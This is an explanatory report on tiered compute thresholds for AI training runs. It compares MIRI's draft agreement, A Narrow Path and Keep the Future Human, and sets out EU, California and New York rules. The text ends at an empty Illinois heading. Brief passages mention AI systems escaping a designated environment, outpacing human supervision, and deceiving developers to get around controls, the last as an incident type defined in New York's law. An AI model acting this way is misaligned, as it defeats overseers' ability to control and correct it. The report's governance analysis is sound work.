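# Tiered compute thresholds for notifying, licensing and banning AI training runs

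## What is a compute tier, and why would a rule use one?

Tiered compute thresholds are rules that sort AI training runs by how much computation they use and put heavier duties on the larger ones. A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps on specialised chips to gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A compute tier is a range of total computation, and every developer whose run falls within that range has the same duties.

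Governments have already set single compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025). People who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, have drafted stricter plans with several thresholds each. These include the draft international agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit; "A Narrow Path", from the campaign group ControlAI; and "Keep the Future Human", by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

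### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Compute thresholds are based on the total FLOP in a training run. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Some writers use "FLOPS" for speed, which can cause confusion, so Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends FLOP for totals and FLOP/s for the performance of chips. The distinction matters because several plans limit both the size of a run and the speed of the cluster that performs it.

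Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 16 × 10^15, or 1.6 × 10^16, operations each second. From there the time for any total is a division:

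- 10^22 FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, about a week.
- 10^24 FLOP takes 62.5 million seconds, about two years.

MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring at clusters of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days as the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. Real runs are slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

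Training also comes in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. Post-training is any training that follows, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

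Regulators must choose which stages count towards a threshold. Heim would count only pre-training, because customers repeatedly fine-tune the same base model and reporting each time would be a burden with little benefit. A year later he co-authored the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters. MIRI sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. The total usually excludes experiments and abandoned trials. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, counts only the final training run. By that count, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

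### The ladder of duties

A full ladder has four rungs.

- Below the lowest line, a developer trains freely and tells no one.
- Above the notification line, the developer must report or register the run or the model. The authority learns of it, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer.
- Above the licensing line, the developer needs permission first, and the authority can refuse or attach conditions.
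- Above the ban line, there is nothing to apply for.

Few schemes use all four. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, sorts their thresholds into two kinds: strict thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, and regulated thresholds, above which it requires licensing or monitoring. MIRI's draft combines notification and licensing. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the governing body can pause the run partway. The draft also allows for exemptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Ban thresholds in the surveyed proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

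### Why count computation?

Regulators in many fields use a crude number to decide who falls under a rule. Heim's examples include the weight of a car or a drone and the height of a building. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard but imperfect regulatory tool, since most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. The case for basing thresholds on compute rests mainly on four of its properties.

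A developer can work out a run's total compute before training starts, using either of two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed they are likely to achieve. The second uses the model's design and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies already make these estimates because large runs cost millions of dollars. Erben and colleagues estimate, from limited public information, that a developer would know a run will cross a threshold roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. Knowing in advance also lets a developer tighten security before there is anything to steal.

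Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a training run used. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its training data. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both the hardware-based and the design-based estimates, so that a mismatch would reveal a false declaration. So far, though, the regulations reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

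Cost also rises with compute, which keeps small developers out of the upper tiers. At the price Heim assumed in 2024, $1.80 an hour for an H100, 10^24 FLOP costs about $500,000 with chips at full speed. At half speed the cost doubles, which is close to MIRI's estimate of around $1 million. By the same arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million to $100 million, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can manage runs at the frontier, once or twice a year each. Cost excludes fewer developers at lower thresholds. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs perhaps $10,000, which a university laboratory can afford, and MIRI claims only that hobbyists and ordinary users will not cross that threshold by accident. It is also harder to know how many developers a low threshold would cover. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23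 FLOP could easily be four times its projections.

Compute roughly tracks capability, which is its most important property for safety and also its most disputed. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and how well a model predicts text. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger runs gave lower prediction error. The link to useful skills is looser. Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Better algorithms and data also keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Still, a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Heim contrasts this with benchmark scores, which a developer might lower on purpose without making the model less capable.

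### Why not test the model instead?

A compute threshold lets an authority refuse a training run before a dangerous model exists. A rule could instead require testing each model for dangerous capabilities and restrict the ones that fail, which MIRI researchers say they would ideally do. But a model can't be tested until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. A compute threshold is also harder to cross by mistake, whereas a developer might discover only after training that a model had passed a capability limit.

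*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that evaluations of dangerous capabilities do not address unknown failure modes. Evaluators have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay in detecting dangers, but an authority would still need a way to choose which runs to watch, and compute is the obvious candidate.

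How much the delay matters depends on the aim of the rule. If a regulator wants to control the release of risky models, testing them after training and before release is early enough. Heim, Pistillo and colleagues, and Erben and colleagues all defend compute thresholds mainly for this setting. Heim's scheme uses the threshold as a first filter. Models above it undergo capability tests, and the results determine which further rules apply. After a false alarm, the developer has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation.

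Under a ban, crossing the compute threshold decides the outcome, whereas in Heim's scheme it only triggers further scrutiny. Heim writes that he generally has reservations about compute as a sole measure, but might relax them if the threshold is high enough and the burden fairly low. A ban at 10^24 FLOP meets neither condition. The general literature on compute thresholds therefore supports the lower tiers much better than it supports a ban, and plans that include a ban need a further argument.

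MIRI argues for a low line because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI accepts that this means setting the line below models that it does not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. It also concedes that a line at 10^24 is a gamble, since that much compute could turn out to be enough to train superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence would take far more compute, or that warning signs will appear in time, has little reason to accept such a low line.

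### Where existing models fall

Known models are hard to place on the scale because developers of most closed models from 2026 publish no compute figures. Heim had already noted in 2024 that companies were disclosing totals less often, probably for competitive reasons. Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, among the companies making reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Most of the figures below are outside estimates. The last column gives the time that 100,000 H100s would need at full speed.

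| Model | Developer | Estimated training FLOP | Source | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | about 3 × 10^24 | derived from the DeepSeek-R1 figure | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 4 × 10^24 | MIRI | 11 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | about 5 × 10^24 | MIRI | 14 hours |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI; Anthropic | 1–4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | 1 to 5 days |
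| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Epoch AI | 17 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | 58 days |

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, so subtracting the fifth of the budget that went to post-training gives the V3 figure. The GPT-4 row uses Epoch's range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch calls similar to GPT-4. The hardware method gives a rough check. According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each about a third as fast as an H100, for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch's range implies that they averaged between 15% and 60% of their top speed.

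Some of these numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. For Claude Opus 4, the range is 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27, which runs from below the EU's threshold to above every ban threshold in the plans. When developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability.

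In September 2026, more than a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest known run on Epoch's list, though probably not the largest that exists. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that rate from Grok 4 would give about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said GPT-6 Astra, which began to roll out that September, was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Even at the speed of the older H100, that many chips could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or about 2.6 × 10^26 in a month and 8.6 × 10^26 in a hundred days. Without the length of the run and the average speed of the chips, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. OpenAI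 has since published how well its base models predict text, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but those are measurements of models that already exist.

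## Which plans set several levels, and how did they choose the numbers?

Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, three set several compute thresholds. These are *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and MIRI's draft agreement, the newest of the eight. Four others concentrate on verification and don't set compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets only one, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

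All three plans are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, but their ban thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. ControlAI and Aguirre would allow a training run with up to twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. MIRI would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-V3. The gap comes partly from the ban's role in each plan and partly from how each plan deals with uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous.

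### One duty at a time

The individual duties are older than the plans that combine them. In 2023 different researchers argued for different duties, several of which Pistillo and colleagues list. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large AI models, which amounts to a notification threshold. In October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to know who their customers are. Later that month, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *Taking Control*, a set of policies against extinction risk from AI. They also drafted a treaty whose main provision, as Wasil explains in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit.

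Other proposals from these years concern institutions more than compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, cites a 2023 scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues for certifying whole jurisdictions, the draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and a 2024 proposal from the campaign group PauseAI.

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, also argued for hard caps. He based much of his case on an estimate that about 10^25 FLOP was enough to train a model that matches typical people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, since GPT-4 had taken roughly that much. He suspected that the same amount might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. He wrote that nobody knew what a tenfold increase would bring, and that it could be like the difference between a three-year-old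 and a thirty-year-old. He expected companies under a cap to put their resources into better and more varied models of the same size.

A cap alone does not regulate the models below it. Chapter 8 of "Keep the Future Human" (Aguirre, 2025) separates the AI developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. A prohibition needs a clear definition and practical verification, which a compute threshold can supply. Managing the powerful general systems that already exist involves many grey areas and requires strong government institutions. A plan that divides the problem this way needs at least one threshold below the ban.

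### Bans above the frontier

*A Narrow Path* is a policy proposal from ControlAI (*2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, 2025). Its lead author, Miotti, had already co-written the compute-cap treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* uses an April 2025 edition, but the plan is older, since Aguirre discusses it in an essay from early 2025. *A Narrow Path* says that AI development is on an uncontrolled course towards human extinction. Its proposals to policymakers have three phases, the first of which concerns safety.

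According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, the plan has four compute lines:

- A developer needs a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP.
- Nobody may train above 10^27 FLOP.
- A data centre needs a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s.
- No data centre may exceed 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s.

The two licensing figures also appear in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments. The three tiers in its "three-tiered licensing system" are kinds of licence, not levels of compute. Developers need a licence to train a large model, cloud providers and data centres need one to operate at scale, and companies need one to build an application on a licensed model.

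ControlAI's brief uses compute thresholds to decide who must apply for a licence, but it sets no ban in FLOP. Instead, the regulator would prohibit certain capabilities, even in models below the compute thresholds. These include general intelligence beyond the human level, escape from a designated environment and the improvement of one AI system by another. "A Narrow Path" adds a ban based on compute alone, at 10^27 FLOP.

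ControlAI does not explain in the brief why it chose 10^25 or 10^17. The 10^25 figure matches the EU AI Act's threshold and Aguirre's rough estimate for GPT-4, but that is weak evidence of how ControlAI chose it. ControlAI also proposes that an AI Safety Board set the final licensing thresholds.

"Keep the Future Human" sets the same two totals but attaches a different duty to the lower one. Aguirre published the essay on its own website on 28 February 2025. He wants to rule out superintelligence and steer companies away from full artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and expert-level intelligence.

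In Aguirre's own text, the 10^25 FLOP line is a reporting threshold, though *How to Catch a GPU* labels it a licensing regime. Governments would require developers to calculate the compute used for every model above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^18 FLOP/s in operation, and report it to a regulator, at first as quarterly good-faith estimates. In the worked example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, companies operating in the United States enter such runs in a government database.

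Under Aguirre's plan, permission depends mainly on what a system can do. A developer whose model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training, but Aguirre sets no compute threshold for this requirement. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, which is the plan's closest equivalent to a compute licence.

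Aguirre also proposes an intermediate compute threshold, which affects legal liability. He would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing, with credible estimates, that its model's compute was below the threshold. Aguirre sets this threshold at least ten times below his caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for operation. A developer above it could still qualify for ordinary, fault-based liability, but would have to make a safety case, for example that the model is weak, narrow or provably controllable.

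He set the ban at runs above 10^27 FLOP because that was more compute than had been used to train any AI system by early 2025. He allows that a larger or smaller figure might prove right as people learn how capability scales with compute. The cap would not outlaw any system built by then, but his reasoning gives no evidence that a model just under the cap would be safe.

Setting the cap above every existing model also fits poorly with another part of the essay, because it lets companies build systems larger than any that anyone has tested. Aguirre recommends a precautionary principle for deciding where to stop, and calls building systems and then deciding whether they are unsafe "a dangerous road". He argues that companies face enormous pressure to use a system once they have paid for it, and that other people may steal it.

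Aguirre's high cap is defensible because he doesn't rely on it alone. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He therefore relies on liability and licensing to control AGI, and uses the cap as a backstop against a runaway from AGI to superintelligence. He also expects the cap to become less effective as methods improve. He points to a study of image recognition in which a given level of performance needed 2.5 times less computation each year, and says that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. He proposes lowering the cap later to compensate.

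Each plan sets its speed limits in a fixed ratio to its training totals. Dividing the total by the speed gives 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, at both levels of Aguirre's plan, and 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, at both levels of "A Narrow Path". Aguirre points out that a cluster at his reporting speed would reach his reporting total in several months. A single data centre at ControlAI's maximum speed could perform only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the speed limit would stop most developers well before they reached the total at which training is banned.

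Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a model, whereas ControlAI's limit applies to the data centre. In 2023 he argued that people can't meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do. He estimated that a GPT-4-class model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. His 2025 limit is at least 10,000 times higher. Larger models need more computation for each word, which reduces the speed advantage, but a system at the limit could still work far faster than its supervisors.

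Aguirre says he would also endorse "A Narrow Path". He thinks it would require more political will than his own plan, because it routes all frontier development through a single international body and relies on categorical prohibitions.

### A ban below the frontier

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement with fifteen articles in November 2025 (MIRI, *Summary*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the advance of AI capabilities until people can build superintelligence safely. The team thinks this could take decades. It wants the halt to begin before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, since such systems might improve AI faster than governments could respond. This is an earlier stopping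 point than Aguirre's cap aims for.

The draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also require developers to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

Licensing plays a smaller part here than in the other plans because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could license advanced AI competently. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align such systems with human values, and a licensing authority is only useful if it can tell a safe run from an unsafe one. ControlAI and Aguirre would make the developer demonstrate safety first. If MIRI is right about alignment, an honest developer of a sufficiently advanced system could not do so, and a strict licensing regime would refuse the same runs that MIRI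 bans. The practical disagreement is therefore about how reliably regulators would refuse, and how early in the growth of capabilities they should start.

MIRI explains the numbers in its post on the FLOP thresholds, starting from the uncertainty about how much compute it would take to build superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The obvious way to reduce that uncertainty is to extrapolate from scaling laws, which companies use to predict a large model's error from small trial runs. This requires a further step, because a model's error in predicting text has no direct meaning for safety and a forecaster has to connect it to something that matters. One approach is to ask how hard it would be to distinguish the model's output from a person's. Another is to show that the error tracks scores on a benchmark, and then that the benchmark reflects real-world ability, which is notoriously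 difficult.

Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt had already stopped this progress. That is awkward for negotiators, who would get good evidence for a threshold only after adopting one.

MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after publication, and cites a 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a 10^24 FLOP run on the day the agreement begins would produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are in that range, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's ban would therefore probably still permit new models about as capable as good open models of 2025, even though its threshold is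 far below the frontier in FLOP. MIRI suspects that the compute needed is now falling much faster than threefold a year, in which case the permitted models would be more capable still.

MIRI argues that current models may already be close to dangerous capabilities. Some AI companies say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence suggests that AI speeds up research inside the companies, and OpenAI has announced a plan for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about automated AI research because its draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If many people had an AI that could do such research, inspectors would struggle to tell who was breaking the rule.

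MIRI concludes from these points that the line should sit well below the frontier. It distinguishes this precaution from the goal of ensuring that nobody ever trains a model more capable than existing ones. Someone worried mainly about job losses might have that goal, because even a marginal improvement could greatly affect employment. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is above that of the best existing model, and sets the line below the frontier only because it can't say how far above.

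The monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP also guards against new algorithms developed after the agreement. Inspectors would probably keep a whitelist of older algorithms for monitored runs, so they would catch a developer who used a newer method. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that secret research on algorithms and data after the agreement would not make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. Large hidden clusters would remain a problem wherever the line was.

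MIRI gives no separate reason in its post for banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and could modify them with post-training up to that limit. Without the limit, a developer could keep improving an old frontier model indefinitely.

MIRI's reasoning makes a fair case for a line somewhere below the frontier, if one shares its estimate of the danger, but not for 10^24 in particular. A negotiator who accepted every step could still choose 10^23, or 10^25 as in the "Pause Button" paper, and no calculation would settle the matter. MIRI calls the thresholds its best current guess, says it isn't tied to them and expects much more deliberation during treaty talks. It also notes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a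 run of 10^24, which favors a higher threshold, but it chose to give this little weight. It acknowledges that a threshold set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value.

### What the numbers count

The same number can cover different runs in different plans because the plans count computation differently. Aguirre counts most broadly, including every computation that could have affected the result, such as preparing the data, fine-tuning, and training any other model that supplied training material. He leaves out trial models that a person has looked at and discarded.

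This matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the smaller one took only 10^22. Under Aguirre's rule, the smaller model inherits the larger one's compute, so its developer must report it. If an authority counted only the smaller model's own training, the developer would not have to report it under a 10^25 FLOP threshold. A proposal on an online forum also counts the whole graph of computations behind a model. It sets two thresholds on the graph's size but leaves licensing and registration for later work.

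The three plans treat post-training differently. Aguirre counts its compute toward the total, and MIRI sets a separate limit for it. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer who modifies a licensed model needs an application licence, and approval is automatic if the change brings no significant gain in capability. This rule would cover a modification that used little compute but made a model much more capable, which a FLOP limit would not. But someone has to measure the gain, a judgement the authority would not have to make under a FLOP limit.

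The table lists the thresholds in the three plans and the single threshold in the "Pause Button" paper. FLOP figures give a training run's total compute, and FLOP/s figures give computing speed.

| | *A Narrow Path* | Keep the Future Human | MIRI's draft agreement | "Pause Button" paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Andrea Miotti and colleagues | Anthony Aguirre | Aaron Scher and colleagues | Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues |
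| Date | 2025 (April edition) | February 2025 | November 2025 | 2025 |
| Duties begin | 10^25 FLOP: licence | 10^25 FLOP: report and register | 10^22 FLOP: declare, get approval, accept monitoring | no lower line |
| Compute no longer shields a developer from strict liability | no such line | 10^26 FLOP or lower | no such line | no such line |
| Training banned | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
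| Post-training | licence, depending on the gain in capability | counts towards the total | banned above 10^23 FLOP | no separate line |
| Duties begin, by speed | 10^17 FLOP/s: data centre needs a licence | 10^18 FLOP/s: report, and get regular permission for the cluster | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s): monitored facility | no line |
| Maximum speed | 10^19 FLOP/s for a data centre | 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | no line | no line |

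## What must developers report, and which laws already require it?

A notification rule sets who must report, when, what they must disclose and what the authority can do with the information. In the European Union and the United States, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify an authority about a particular model because of the compute used to train it. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the largest models, and New York and Illinois will also register those companies from 1 January 2027. The US federal government reviews some models before release, but the review is voluntary and has no compute threshold.

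### Registration in the plans

In Aguirre's worked example in Keep the Future Human, developers register training runs starting at 10^25 FLOP, and the custodian of the hardware (whoever controls the chips) reports the total computation performed on it, so the agency could compare the two. If a custodian reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its customers had registered runs totalling only 10^25, the agency would have a reason to ask about the rest. The gap might have an innocent explanation, since data centres also run finished models and small experiments.

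Aguirre suggests giving companies about a year to comply. Later, custodians would report to an international agency as well as their own government, and the chips' verification system, once updated, would send usage figures directly to that agency.

Aguirre's plan also requires some developers to register because of what their systems can do, regardless of compute. He rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a developer must register before training a system that is strong in two of the three. He rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several games, as strong in generality and intelligence, so its developer would have to register. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so this rule would not cover it, but its estimated 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP would put it in the compute register.

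MIRI's draft agreement would not require developers to declare training runs below 10^22 FLOP, but even these runs would take place in a monitored facility if they used a cluster of more than 16 H100s. Someone with 15 H100s at home could train a model without declaring it for a little over a week at full speed before reaching the limit.

### The European Union

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though the developer can dispute this. Under Article 52, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include evidence that the model meets the threshold or will meet it.

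The two-week limit gives the Commission little or no warning. Erben and colleagues estimated that a developer knows one to three weeks before a run starts that it will cross the threshold, so the deadline would fall between a week before the start and a week after. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a developer with that many chips could finish training before the notification was due.

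The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to train, but the Commission can later require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

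The lower EU figure is 10^23 FLOP. The Commission introduced it in guidelines of July 2025 as an indicative sign that a model counts as general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the definition despite using more compute. Providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation, which includes the compute used for training
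- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data.

They do not have to notify the Commission unless they also reach the higher threshold. Some of these duties are lighter for open-source models.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers got two more years to comply for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

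### California

California passed the first of the three state laws. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million counts as a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

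Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

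SB 53 does not create a register of training runs or developers. A company can start a run above 10^26 FLOP in California without telling the state, and the public may first hear of the model when the company releases it.

### New York

New York amended its AI law before it took effect, making it more like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

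The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended law, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue test. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold. It does not mention the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs served as training data, which Aguirre would count.

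A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, before the run passes that threshold. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate such a model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Of the state laws, this comes closest to requiring something before training, but the Act has no approval step. A company can begin once it has filed its statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

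The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three people to contact, and the company must renew it every two years or when these details change. New York uses compute to decide which companies must report, but the Act does not require them to list their training runs, or the dates or compute of those runs. The public report that accompanies a release doesn't have to give a compute figure either. The new state office that administers the Act could change this, because it decides what else the statement must contain and can adopt further reporting rules.

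The office, known as DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*).

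Once the Act takes effect, large developers will have to send DIGIT summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could give the state its earliest information about an unreleased model. They are exempt from public-records requests, but DIGIT can share them with other government bodies.

Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

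The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute, in one of several specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If someone stole a frontier model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, the developer would usually have nothing to report under this provision.

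The revenue test leaves another gap. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million to $100 million, which a start-up with wealthy investors could afford before it had much revenue. The start-up would have to report incidents and publish basic information at release, but not register, publish a safety framework or summarise its internal risks. The Act's main penalties also apply only to large developers.

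Those penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can also charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement, or about $365,000 a year. These are small sums for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

### Illinois

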